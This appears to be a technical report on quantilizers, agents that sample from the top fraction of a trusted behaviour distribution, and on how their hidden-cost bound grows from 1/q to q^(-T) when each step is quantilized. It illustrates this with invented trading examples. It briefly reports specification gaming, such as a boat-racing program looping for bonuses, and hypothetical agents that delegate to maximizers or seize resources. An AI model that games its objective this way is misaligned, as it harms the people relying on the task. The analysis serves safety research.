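# Quantilizing each action or the whole plan: how the cost bound grows with the horizon

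## What is a quantilizer, and what does its cost bound promise?

A quantilizer is a decision-making agent designed not to seek out the best option it can find. It starts from a distribution over options that its operators trust, such as the things a competent person might do in the same situation, ranks those options by a utility function, and picks one at random from the top slice. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea in 2015. Her 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, set it out in full. The design limits even harms that nobody specified. An agent that draws from the top tenth of the trusted distribution causes, on average, at most ten times the harm that the trusted distribution causes. That guarantee covers one choice. Most agents make many, and the amount of harm the guarantee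 allows depends on whether the designer applies the rule afresh at every step or once to a complete plan.

### The harms that a utility function leaves out

Theorists usually model an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer, which scores every available option and takes the one with the highest average score. This can cause harm when the score omits something important. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market that has no regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects milder cases that have already happened. In one, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one spot to hit the same bonus repeatedly, without finishing the race. In another, simulated creatures that evolved to walk fast grew very long legs and fell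 over.

In each case the score matched the designer's wishes well enough for ordinary behaviour, but not for the extreme actions a maximizer tends to choose. Taylor's remedy is to keep the agent close to ordinary behaviour without limiting it to average results. If people almost never try to reduce cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal disease, an agent that samples from what people do will rarely try it either, however well it scores.

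### The definition, with an example

Take an invented case. A program places one order each morning for an investment fund, and its utility function is expected profit. The *base distribution* is the trusted distribution over options, here the probability that the fund's cautious human trader would place each order. The *fraction q* is the share of base probability that the agent keeps, counted from the best option downwards. With q = 0.1 it samples from the trader's top 10% (author's own figures throughout):

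| Order | Chance under the base distribution | Expected profit | Chance under the 0.1-quantilizer | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy a few shares before an earnings report | 15% | 3 | 50% | 3.3 |
| Borrow heavily to buy more | 4.99% | 8 | 49.9% | 10 |
| Flood the market with fake orders | 0.01% | 50 | 0.1% | 10 |

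The last column shows the *density ratio*, which is how many times more likely an option is under the agent than under the base distribution. The two best orders together make up only 5% of the trader's behaviour. The quantilizer makes each of them 1/q = 10 times more likely, which accounts for half of its probability, and gives the other half to the next-best order.

Definitions differ slightly on how to treat that partly included order. Carey follows Taylor in ordering tied options arbitrarily. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed form that avoids the arbitrary choice. It uses the lowest utility level with at most q of the base probability above it. Options above that level get their base probability divided by q, options below it get nothing, and options exactly at the level share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

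At q = 1 the agent imitates the trader. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches maximization over the orders the trader might place. An order the trader would never place has probability zero at every q. The distance between these extremes can be measured in *bits of selection*, the base-2 logarithm of the density ratio. One choice from the top tenth uses at most log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. A maximizer would place the fake orders every morning, which gives them a density ratio of 10,000 and uses about 13.3 bits.

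### The bound in three lines

A *hidden cost* is a non-negative harm that the utility function omits and that has a small expected value under the base distribution. In the example, it is the market crash that fake orders might cause. P(a) is the base probability of option a, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) is its hidden cost.

1. By construction, Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every option a.
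2. Because c(a) is never negative, Q(a)·c(a) ≤ P(a)·c(a)/q.
3. Adding up over all options, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

Suppose the trader's habits carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash each morning, all of it from the fake orders. With q = 0.1, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000, and in the table it equals that bound. The bound rises to 1 in 100 at q = 0.01 and to 1 at q = 0.0001, where it gives no protection.

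The argument for the bound uses neither the utility function nor any description of the cost, so the bound holds for every non-negative cost at once, including costs nobody has thought of, and however badly the designer chose the utility function. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random draw is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected any of the apples. The factor 1/q is an upper limit, and the actual cost can be much lower. If the hidden harm had come from holding the existing portfolio, say because one of its companies was poisoning a river, the 0.1-quantilizer would have caused none of it on any morning it traded, because it never picks the order to hold.

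### Why nothing does better under the same limit

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility among all strategies whose density ratio never exceeds 1/q. In the example, a limit of 10 on the density ratio caps the probability of the fake orders at 0.1% and of the heavy borrowing at 49.9%. The quantilizer gives the most profitable order as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next most profitable, until the probabilities sum to 1. Any other strategy within the caps puts some probability on a worse order while a better one is below its cap, so moving that probability to the better order would raise expected profit.

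The density ratio matters because it determines how large a strategy's expected hidden cost can be. Carey's version of the proof shows this by constructing the worst hidden cost for any given strategy. It puts the entire cost on the option with the largest density ratio, scaled so that the average cost under the base distribution stays the same. The strategy's expected cost is then the base cost multiplied by its largest density ratio. Any strategy with higher expected utility than the q-quantilizer must have a density ratio above 1/q for some option, so some hidden cost exists that makes its expected cost more than 1/q times the base cost.

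The same construction is an argument against a popular alternative, maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. An agent that does this still tends to settle on one action. When actions vary continuously, like the force a robot applies to a joint, any single action has base probability zero, and Carey notes that the possible loss then has no limit.

### What the bound takes for granted

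The second line of the proof fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the trader's orders carry a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden harm of 1. If the harmful half earns more profit, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only from that half and loses 1 every time, although the base distribution loses nothing on average (author's example). Carey's extended theorem allows for hidden benefits of up to b. If the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q + b(1 − q)/q. At q = 0.1 the second term is nine times b, so even modest hidden benefits can make this bound much larger than the original k/q.

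The base distribution must also be safe on average, because the bound multiplies its risk by 1/q. At q = 0.1, a base risk of 1 in 20 guarantees only that the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 2. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, and the usual answer is human behaviour. MIRI's account gives the example of a plain satisficer, an agent content with any option above some threshold, which might meet its threshold by building a maximizer and handing over the decision. A quantilizer avoids this only to the extent that the base distribution makes such delegation rare, and the same is true of seizing money or computers in pursuit of the goal.

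The agent needs to be able to sample from the base distribution, but it doesn't need a formula for it. It can draw N options, rank them by utility, and pick one at random from the best m, where m = qN. Each draw has at most a 1/m chance of being picked, so the probability of picking any given option a is at most N·P(a)/m, which is P(a)/q. The cost bound therefore holds exactly with finite sampling (author's derivation). A smaller q requires more computation, since q = 0.01 takes at least a hundred draws, each of which must be scored. Carey's experiments had a harder starting point. They used recordings of people performing a task and a neural network trained to copy the best of them, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in the copying.

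Even when its assumptions hold, a quantilizer gives up some performance for safety, and some researchers think it gives up too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Taylor's work among methods that limit the amount of optimization. It expects these methods not to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. The example gives this some support, since the quantilizer's average profit is 5.5 and the maximizer's is 50. But the comparison settles little, because the 50 comes from fraud. How much legitimate performance a quantilizer gives up depends on how much good work lies outside ordinary behaviour. The *Quantilization* topic page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research first appeared, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

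### When to imitate, quantilize or maximize

Carey expressed the question of when the guarantee is worth having as what he calls a robust reward problem. It has four parts: a set of options, a stated reward U, a set of hidden rewards that might be the true ones, and a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as the base distribution. True performance is the stated reward plus the hidden reward, so a hidden cost is a negative hidden reward. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if their average hidden reward is at least −k. A good teacher may therefore leave things out of the instructions but must then show them in the demonstrations. The best strategy has the highest worst-case performance over the hidden rewards that k-adequacy allows.

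Which strategy wins depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can get. The trading example, with k = 0.1, gives these guaranteed performances (author's arithmetic from Carey's theorems and proofs):

| Possible hidden rewards | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0, no lower limit | 1.05 | 4.54 | −950 |
| Never below −20, no upper limit | 1.05 | −14.46 | 30 |
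| No limit in either direction | 1.05 | none | none |

The first row is Taylor's setting, where some quantilizer always gives the best guarantee. The best q depends on the numbers. For this fund, q = 0.05 does even better, at 6.08. If the trader's average hidden cost were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the best q would be 0.2. If it were 2, which is more than the trader's average profit, the best choice would be plain imitation.

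In the second row the losses have a floor, so the maximizer can withstand the worst of them. The quantilizer does badly because, in the worst case, every order it might place has a hidden reward of −20. The trader's average stays at −0.1 because the quiet orders, which the quantilizer never places, have a hidden benefit of about 4.9. Carey concludes that either imitation or maximization has the best guarantee here. His printed theorem is that no strategy can be guaranteed to beat either one, which is slightly more than he proves. His proof gives a weighted average of the two guarantees, which is enough for the conclusion.

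If hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some option more often than the base distribution does and another less often. If the first option has a huge hidden harm and the second has a hidden benefit that offsets it on average in the demonstrations, they will look harmless, but the strategy's losses can be arbitrarily large.

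The case for quantilizing therefore assumes that what the utility function omits is mostly harm. That is plausible for a narrow task such as trading within rules, but much less so where ordinary actions can do either great good or great harm. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary options tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### From one choice to many

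The fund places an order every morning, so we need three more terms. The *horizon T* is the number of times the agent chooses an action, about 20 for a month of trading. A *trajectory* is the full record of states and actions in one run, here the month's prices, holdings and orders. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, for every history, such as "buy the index fund after three days of falling prices, and otherwise hold".

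Carey handles tasks with many steps by treating whole policies as the options and adding up stated and hidden rewards over the entire run. The three-line proof then applies unchanged, with P(a) now the base probability of a complete policy. In this method, called *whole-plan quantilization*, the agent samples one plan or policy from the top fraction q of complete ones and carries it out. In *per-step quantilization*, the agent instead samples a new action each morning from the top fraction q of the base distribution's actions. The per-step method is usually far easier to run, since scoring one order takes less work than scoring a month of orders, but the general bound weakens with every repetition.

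## Where does the factor q^(-T) come from?

MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper lists poor behaviour in repeated games as one limit of ordinary quantilizers. A program that trades from the top tenth every morning can make a given order up to 10 times likelier than the fund's human trader would. These factors multiply, so it can make a given pair of orders up to 100 times likelier and a given month of 20 orders up to 10^20 times likelier. An answer in the LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* similarly notes that an agent that chains together 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile of human behaviour, has not picked a 99th-percentile policy and loses the usual guarantee.

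### The environment cancels and the choices multiply

In a run of two mornings, the fund starts in situation s1, the agent places order a1, the market moves the fund to s2, the agent places a2, and the run ends in s3. W stands for the world's probabilities, such as how prices respond to an order. P and Q are again the action probabilities of the base distribution and the quantilizer, now given the history so far, and h2 is the history s1, a1, s2.

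1. Under the base distribution, the trajectory has probability W(s1) · P(a1 | s1) · W(s2 | s1, a1) · P(a2 | h2) · W(s3 | h2, a2).
2. Under the per-step quantilizer, it has probability W(s1) · Q(a1 | s1) · W(s2 | s1, a1) · Q(a2 | h2) · W(s3 | h2, a2).
3. Dividing the second by the first cancels every W term. What remains is Q(a1 | s1)/P(a1 | s1) times Q(a2 | h2)/P(a2 | h2).
4. Each of these ratios is at most 1/q, as for any single choice, so the density ratio of the trajectory is at most 1/q². With T choices there are T such ratios, and the limit is q^(-T).
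5. Let c be any non-negative hidden cost of the whole trajectory. Multiplying by c and adding up over all trajectories shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most q^(-T) times that of the base distribution.

The product in step 3 is standard in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) defines the ratio for a T-step run as a product of action ratios, with no term for the environment. The application to quantilizers in steps 4 and 5 is this report's own derivation.

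As with a single choice, the bound holds however the agent ranks its options. It could rank orders by tomorrow's profit or by the fund's expected value at the end of the month, and it could change its utility function every morning. The market can also have any amount of randomness, but its response must depend on the orders and not on who places them. If other traders behaved differently on learning that a program was trading, the W terms in steps 1 and 2 would differ, leaving an extra ratio with no upper bound.

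The trajectory ratio also has to exist. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, points out that the ratio does not exist if one process can make even a single move that the other never makes. A quantilizer only makes moves the trader could make, so the trader could have reached every situation the quantilizer reaches, though perhaps only by a very unlikely route.

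### An exact description of the quantilizer's runs

If there are no ties, we can replace the inequality with an equation. An action in its step's top fraction contributes 1/q to the product, and any other action contributes zero. A trajectory's density ratio is therefore exactly q^(-T) if all its actions are in their steps' top fractions, and zero otherwise.

Under the base distribution, each action has probability q of landing in its step's top fraction, whatever happened before. All T actions therefore do so with probability q^T in any fixed environment, deterministic or random. The per-step quantilizer discards all other trajectories and divides the probabilities of the rest by q^T, so its distribution over trajectories is exactly the base distribution conditioned on every action lying in its step's top fraction (author's derivation).

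Suppose we kept only the trader's months in which each of the 20 orders came from the better half of what he might have done that morning. These months would have the same distribution as the months of a program that quantilizes every morning at q = 0.5. The next order is equally likely to qualify in every situation, so selecting months this way doesn't make lucky markets more common. About one month in 1,048,576 would qualify, or one every 87,000 years.

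The identity needs a small adjustment when options tie or only partly fit into the top fraction. In the trading example, the order to buy a few shares before an earnings report has a base probability of 15%, of which only 5 percentage points fit into the top tenth. A coin that lands heads a third of the time can decide whether each such order counts as part of the top fraction. The identity then holds exactly if the record includes the coin flips.

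The quantilizer's expected cost is exactly q^(-T) times the part of the base distribution's expected cost that comes from trajectories with every action in the top q fraction. The bound is therefore exact when all of the base cost comes from such trajectories, and an overestimate otherwise.

### A harm that reaches the bound

A harm of this kind is easy to construct. Suppose that each morning the trader either pays back a little of the fund's debt or borrows a little more, with equal probability. Borrowing has the higher expected profit. The lender will call in the whole loan, and ruin the fund, only if the debt rises on all 20 mornings of the month.

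The trader borrows 20 times in a row, and so ruins the fund, with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A program that quantilizes every morning at q = 0.5 keeps only the half of his behaviour it ranks higher, which is to borrow, so it ruins the fund with certainty. This multiplies the expected cost by 2^20, the most the bound allows (author's example).

The general version works for any q and T. At each step, the base distribution takes a "sharp" action with probability q, the utility function prefers sharp actions, and harm follows only if all T actions are sharp. Quantilizing each action then raises the risk from q^T to 1. With q = 0.1 and T = 6, the risk rises from one in a million to certainty.

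A supervisor who checked the program's orders one at a time would find none of them strange, because the trader places the same order every other morning. The utility function isn't badly wrong about any of them either. It leaves out the accumulated debt, but no single order makes that debt dangerous.

### How quickly the factor grows

The table gives q^(-T) for several fractions and horizons. The last column gives the number of steps at which the bound on the quantilizer's risk reaches 1 and so guarantees nothing. It assumes that the base distribution carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster over the whole run, regardless of its length (author's calculations).

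| Fraction q kept at each step | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 100 | Steps until the guarantee is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 10^20 | 10^100 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | about 1.05 million | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 8.2 | about 37,600 | 132 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1,375 |

With a fraction of 0.9, the agent rules out only the worst tenth of ordinary behaviour at each step. Over 20 steps, its guarantee is still slightly better than that of a single choice from the top tenth, but over 100 steps it is thousands of times worse.

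To keep the factor for the whole run at or below F, a designer must set the fraction q at each step to at least F^(-1/T). For F = 10, the minimum q is 0.794 when T = 10, 0.891 when T = 20, 0.977 when T = 100 and 0.998 when T = 1,000.

With a factor of 10 for the whole run, the agent may rule out a share of behaviour close to 2.3/T at each step when the run is long, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. On average, a trader would place about 2.3 orders that the program excludes, whether the trader places 100 orders or 1,000.

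### Fractions that change from step to step

The fraction can vary from morning to morning. If the agent uses q1 on the first morning, q2 on the second and so on, the same derivation gives a limit of 1/(q1 · q2 · … · qT). Over 100 mornings, a limit of 10 allows a fraction of 0.977 every morning. It also allows 0.316 on two mornings or 0.1 on one, with plain imitation on the rest.

The agent can decide along the way when to be selective. It might imitate the trader until an earnings report approaches and then quantilize at 0.1. The bound holds as long as the product of the fractions is at least 0.1 on every possible trajectory. The conditioning identity generally fails in this case because the amount of selection varies between histories.

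Errors in copying the base distribution multiply in the same way. Suppose the program has learned the trader's habits from recordings, and its copy makes some actions up to 1.01 times as likely as they are for him. Each step then contributes a factor of up to 1.01/q. Over 100 steps, the errors alone multiply the bound by 2.7 (author's derivation), about as much as quantilizing at q = 0.99 on every step. If the copy gives any probability to an action the trader would never take, no finite factor bounds the run's expected cost relative to his.

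### Taking the best of n draws at each step

*Best-of-n sampling*, a common relative of the quantilizer, draws n options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. An option must be drawn to be chosen, so its probability is at most n times its base probability. Applying the method at every step gives a trajectory ratio of at most n^T. With n = 2 and T = 20, this is again about 1.05 million.

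*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given option. It is the base probability of drawing an option that scores no higher, raised to the power n, minus the base probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower, also raised to the power n. If no two options tie and each is very unlikely, the density ratio is close to n·F^(n−1), where F is the share of base probability that scores lower. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) covers a case with a continuous range of options, where this formula is exact. The ratio climbs smoothly from 0 for the worst option to n for the best, whereas a quantilizer's ratio jumps from 0 to 1/q at the threshold.

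Best-of-n therefore increases the risk less than a quantilizer with the same cap. In the lending example, best-of-two borrows unless both of its draws are repayments, so it borrows on 75% of mornings. The probability that it borrows on all 20 mornings is about 0.3%. That is 3,325 times the trader's risk, far below the limit of 1.05 million times.

Raising n doesn't always bring the ratio closer to n, either. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outcomes, in which best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n. The density ratio therefore stays below 2 for every n. Over 20 steps it stays below 2^20, while the formula n^T gives 10^60 for n = 1,000. Likewise, if the best option already has a base probability of 30%, a 0.1-quantilizer can make it only 3.3 times likelier.

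Language model researchers usually track the average logarithm of the density ratio, called the *KL divergence*, instead of the ratio's maximum. Beirami and colleagues show that for one best-of-n choice, the KL divergence is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the bound for a sequence of choices is the number of choices times this figure.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports approximate limits of this kind for a model that writes its answers in blocks of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the best of several candidates for each block. The limit is 2.9 with two candidates per block and 27.7 with sixteen. Both are about 15 times the limit for a single choice (author's arithmetic), as expected for answers about 15 blocks long. A log ratio of 27.7 corresponds to a density ratio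 of about a trillion. The limits rise as the blocks get shorter, because the model makes more choices per answer.

### Why the bound is not a forecast

The factor in the lending example depends heavily on how many mornings the debt must rise before the lender calls in the loan. If the threshold is 15 of the 20 mornings, the trader's own risk of ruining the fund is about 2%. The program still ruins the fund with certainty, so the risk grows by a factor of 48. If the threshold is 10 mornings, the trader's risk is 59% and the factor is only 1.7.

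The factor can also be enormous when the harm is negligible. Suppose the market crashes only if someone places fake orders on all 20 mornings, and the trader does this independently each morning with probability 0.0001. His risk of causing a crash is 10^-80. The program that quantilizes at q = 0.1 places fake orders on 0.1% of mornings, so its risk is 10^-60. This is larger by the full factor of 10^20, but still too small to matter.

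Many harms are unrelated to the trajectory ratio. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gives the example of an agent that moves around a circle with an odd number of places. One policy steps clockwise with some probability and otherwise anticlockwise, and the other policy swaps the two probabilities. If the first policy steps clockwise 30% of the time and the second 70%, a run of 20 clockwise steps is about 23 million times more likely under the second (author's figure). But under either policy, the agent spends equal time in every place in the long run, so a harm that depended only on where the agent stood would be equally common under both.

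Importance sampling can estimate the true cost from records of the base distribution, without running the quantilizer. It weights each recorded run by its density ratio. Liu and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the basic version grows exponentially with the length of the run. In some cases, methods that use the time structure of the problem or weight by state visits reduce this to quadratic growth.

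Chen and colleagues show that when the ratios at different steps are independent, the average squared weight is the one-step value raised to the power T. For a per-step quantilizer the one-step value is 1/q, so the average squared weight of a run is again q^(-T) (author's calculation). In the archive of trading months, only about one month in a million gives the analyst any information about a program that quantilizes each step at q = 0.5.

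Much milder differences between policies lead to the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates a variance that rises from 2.8 over 4 steps to 5.8 billion over 64, roughly the rate for a quantilizer with q = 0.7. Exponential variance can also occur with only a handful of states and actions, as in two examples from *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025). In one of them, the only reward comes at the last step, much like a harm that depends on the whole run.

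Designers will therefore rarely be able to learn from past records how close a real task would come to the full factor. They need to know something about how the harm arises. For example, harms that arise separately at each step avoid the factor, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an independence assumption of this kind.

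## What does it mean to quantilize over a whole plan when the world is uncertain?

When prices move unpredictably, the "complete plan" that whole-plan quantilization samples could be a fixed list of orders, a policy that reacts to prices, or a whole trajectory that includes the prices. The 1/q bound holds for the first two. It would also hold for trajectories, but an agent can't choose a trajectory because it doesn't control the prices.

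### Sequences, policies and trajectories

A *fixed action sequence* is a list of 20 orders that the program writes on the first morning and then places regardless of what happens. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, calls this an open-loop plan. The three-line proof applies to such a plan if P(a) is the base probability of the whole list and c(a) is the list's average hidden cost over everything the market might do.

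The base cost in that proof is the cost of drawing a list of trades and following it whatever happens, but the fund's trader responds to news. If he sells whenever a company reports a loss, someone following a list copied from one of his months will sell on the same dates even when every company is doing well. His good safety record is therefore weak evidence that replaying his months is safe (author's argument).

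Quantilizing over policies avoids this problem. We can describe a trader who acts partly at random as if he had chosen in advance which order to place after every possible history, drawing each choice from his usual probabilities. The distribution of his months is unchanged, but each month now comes from a definite policy. The quantilizer ranks these policies by expected utility, averaged over the market's randomness, draws one from the top fraction q and follows it. The market responds to a policy in the same way whoever follows it, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trader's own. Kolb notes in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a research proposal, that Taylor's original definition handles chance in this way.

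The same behaviour can correspond to more than one distribution over policies. Suppose the market opens in one of 1,000 equally likely states, and in each state a trader is equally likely to place a good order worth 1 or a poor one worth 0 (author's example). If he chooses independently in each state, nearly every policy is good in about half of the states, and the top tenth of policies earn about 0.53 on average, against 0.5 for the trader. If his orders are instead either good in every state or poor in every state, the top tenth earn 1. The two cases can't be told apart from the trader's records, because each run shows only one state. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth obeys the cost bound in both cases, but in the first it gains almost nothing over the trader.

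A trajectory also includes the market's moves. We can define a distribution that keeps only the top fraction q of trajectories and makes each one 1/q times as likely, and its expected hidden cost would obey the bound. But many of the fund's best months are good because prices rose, and the program can't choose how prices move.

### Drawing a plan one action at a time

In a deterministic world, the same orders always lead to the same prices, so a sequence of orders fixes the trajectory. The agent can then sample from the top fraction of complete plans without writing out a plan in advance. It reweights each action by the chance that the run will end well:

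1. Let the *top set* be the runs in the top fraction q, so that a run from the base distribution lands in it with probability q.
2. For every history h, let V(h) be the probability that a run that has reached h ends in the top set if the base distribution makes all the remaining choices. At the start V is q. At the end it is 1 for runs in the top set and 0 for all others.
3. At each step, take action a with probability P(a | h) · V(h, a)/V(h), where V(h, a) is the value of V after the action. These probabilities sum to 1 because V(h) is the base distribution's average of V(h, a).
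4. Multiply the step ratios together. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves exactly 1/q for a run in the top set and 0 for any other.

Mathematicians call this reweighting a Doob transform. Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, give the same derivation for random processes in physics. They use it to directly produce runs that meet some condition, since generating ordinary runs and discarding the failures is highly inefficient.

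Suppose the trader in the lending example borrows or repays with equal probability on each of three mornings, and profit rises with the number of mornings he borrows. With q = 0.5, the top set contains the runs in which he borrows at least twice (author's calculations).

| Run | Ratio on morning 1 | Ratio on morning 2 | Ratio on morning 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow, borrow, borrow | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 | 2 |
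| Borrow, borrow, repay | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Borrow, repay, borrow | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Repay, borrow, borrow | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Any run with fewer than two borrowings | – | – | – | 0 |

After two borrowings, the run is sure to end in the top set, so the program goes back to imitating the trader. After a repayment on the first morning, it has to borrow on both remaining mornings. A per-step quantilizer with the same q would borrow on all three mornings, making that run 8 times as likely as under the trader.

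### A coin flip breaks the cancellation

Now suppose a coin flip decides the fund's market situation. If it lands heads, the month ends in the top set whatever the program does. If it lands tails, the month ends there only if the program plants a false rumour about a rival company, which the trader would do with probability 0.001.

The top set has base probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, so q is 0.5005, and under the whole-plan bound the rumour could become at most about twice as likely. But after tails, V is 0.001, and planting the rumour raises it to 1. The reweighted agent therefore plants the rumour every time the coin lands tails, 1,000 times as often as the trader does. If the rumour causes the hidden harm, the expected cost also rises 1,000-fold (author's derivation).

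Suppose instead that the trader had chosen between the two situations himself, with equal probability. The agent would then have reweighted that choice too. It would enter the bad situation 0.002 times as often as the trader and plant the rumour there 1,000 times as often, so doing both would be twice as likely for the agent as for the trader. With a real coin, the bad situation is as common for the agent as for the trader, so nothing offsets the factor of 1,000. That factor depends on how rare the rumour is and hardly at all on q. If the trader planted rumours one time in a million, q would still be about 0.5 and the factor would be a million.

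A quantilizer that chooses among policies handles the coin correctly. The policy "plant the rumour on tails" has a base probability of 0.001, so a 0.5-quantilizer draws it with probability 0.002. The coin lands tails in half of those runs, so the program plants the rumour in one month in 1,000, compared with one in 2,000 for the trader.

We can also carry out this choice step by step if we redefine V as the probability that a policy drawn from the base distribution ranks in the top fraction, given the choices it has revealed so far. The coin flip gives no information about how good a policy is, so V stays at 0.5 when the coin lands tails. Planting the rumour raises V to 1, so the ratio is 2. In general, the product of the ratios is at most 1/q, because chance events never change V (author's derivation). This is difficult because V now depends on what the policy would have done in every situation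 that didn't arise. Kolb thinks it is infeasible to break the choice of a policy down into separate action probabilities.

### Mistaking luck for good choices

The reweighted agent's error is known in *control as probabilistic inference*, an approach that assumes a run turned out well and infers which actions probably led to that result. Levine shows that the inference is exact when the world is deterministic. When outcomes are random, the value of an action becomes the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which a single excellent outcome can dominate. An order that earns 10 or loses 100 with equal probability loses 45 on average, but this formula values it at 9.3, more than a certain gain of 9 (author's arithmetic). Levine attributes this optimism to an assumption that the agent partly controls the world's dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes it as an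 artifact of exact inference.

Agents trained on recorded runs can make the same mistake. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies agents that learn to predict which action preceded a desired return. In its smallest example, the data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always earns 1, and another earns 1 half of the time but averages −2.5 overall. An agent that predicts which action preceded a return of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17, and more data doesn't help.

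In this example, only performance suffers. Half of the recorded runs earn 1, so the cap is 2, and the agent takes the safe action twice as often as in the data and the gamble equally often. The cost bound still holds because the agent chooses before chance determines the outcome. It can fail only when the agent acts after a chance event, as it does after the coin flip (author's observation).

Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent reliably reaches a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the world's moves. By Bayes' rule, this condition holds exactly when chance never changes V, which the cancellation in step 4 needs (author's derivation). To satisfy the condition, they group recorded runs so that a run's group is independent of its luck, and ask the agent for a high group average instead of a high return. On a scale where 1 is the best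 possible average result, this raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048 and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent. The experiments measured returns, not hidden costs.

Levine corrects the optimism by holding the world's dynamics fixed during inference, so that an action's value depends on the average of what follows. This stops the agent from favouring bad gambles, but it doesn't restore the 1/q bound. Once the coin has landed tails, planting the rumour is the only way to reach the top set, so an agent that must end there still plants it every time.

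A softer target helps. If missing the top set multiplies a run's weight by e^(-1) instead of by zero, the agent plants the rumour after tails only 2.7 times as often as the trader does. With e^(-5), the factor is 129 (author's calculations). Kolb proposes a smooth threshold of this sort, which training can gradually sharpen. As it sharpens, the factor approaches 1,000.

Kolb adds that a threshold on trajectories can also make an agent avoid risk. Suppose that the top set contains every trajectory with a profit of at least 3, and that the trader is equally likely to place an order that certainly earns 3 or one that earns 100 half of the time and otherwise nothing. The reweighted agent places the certain order twice as often as the risky one, although the risky one earns 50 on average (author's example).

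### Drawing a new plan every morning

A program that writes down all its orders on the first morning can't use what it learns later. It may therefore seem sensible to draw a new plan every morning from the top fraction q of plans for the remaining days and place only that plan's first order.

Quantilizing over plans again each morning loses the whole-plan bound. On any one morning, every plan that begins with a given order is at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so the order is too. The factors from T mornings multiply, so the general limit is q^(-T), the same as for per-step quantilization.

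One ranking that reaches this limit orders plans by their earliest action and uses later actions only to break ties. In the lending example, a program ranks plans this way if it gives each morning's profit half the weight of the previous morning's, because borrowing today is then worth more than borrowing on all the later mornings together. The top half of its plans are the ones that begin with borrowing. Because it draws a new plan each morning, it borrows on all 20 mornings and is certain to ruin the fund, which the trader does about one time in a million. If it drew a single plan under the same ranking and kept to it, it would borrow on the first morning and then follow the trader's habits, so the risk of ruin would be only twice the trader's.

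Other rankings increase the risk of ruin less. If the program counts every morning's profit equally, the top half of its plans contains many that begin with a repayment. The program borrows with a probability of about 59% early in the month, rising to 100% on the last morning. Its risk of ruin is about 190 times the trader's, far below the limit of 1.05 million times but well above the factor of 2 for a single plan (author's calculations).

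Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same conflict for agents that maximize a quantile of their outcomes, such as the median. Part of the best policy for the whole horizon may no longer be best when the agent reaches it. Decision theorists distinguish agents that re-optimize at every step, and may end up with a dominated result, from resolute agents that keep to their first policy. Gilbert and Weng's algorithm uses resolute choice. A whole-plan quantilizer also needs to be resolute, because its bound covers a single draw of a plan.

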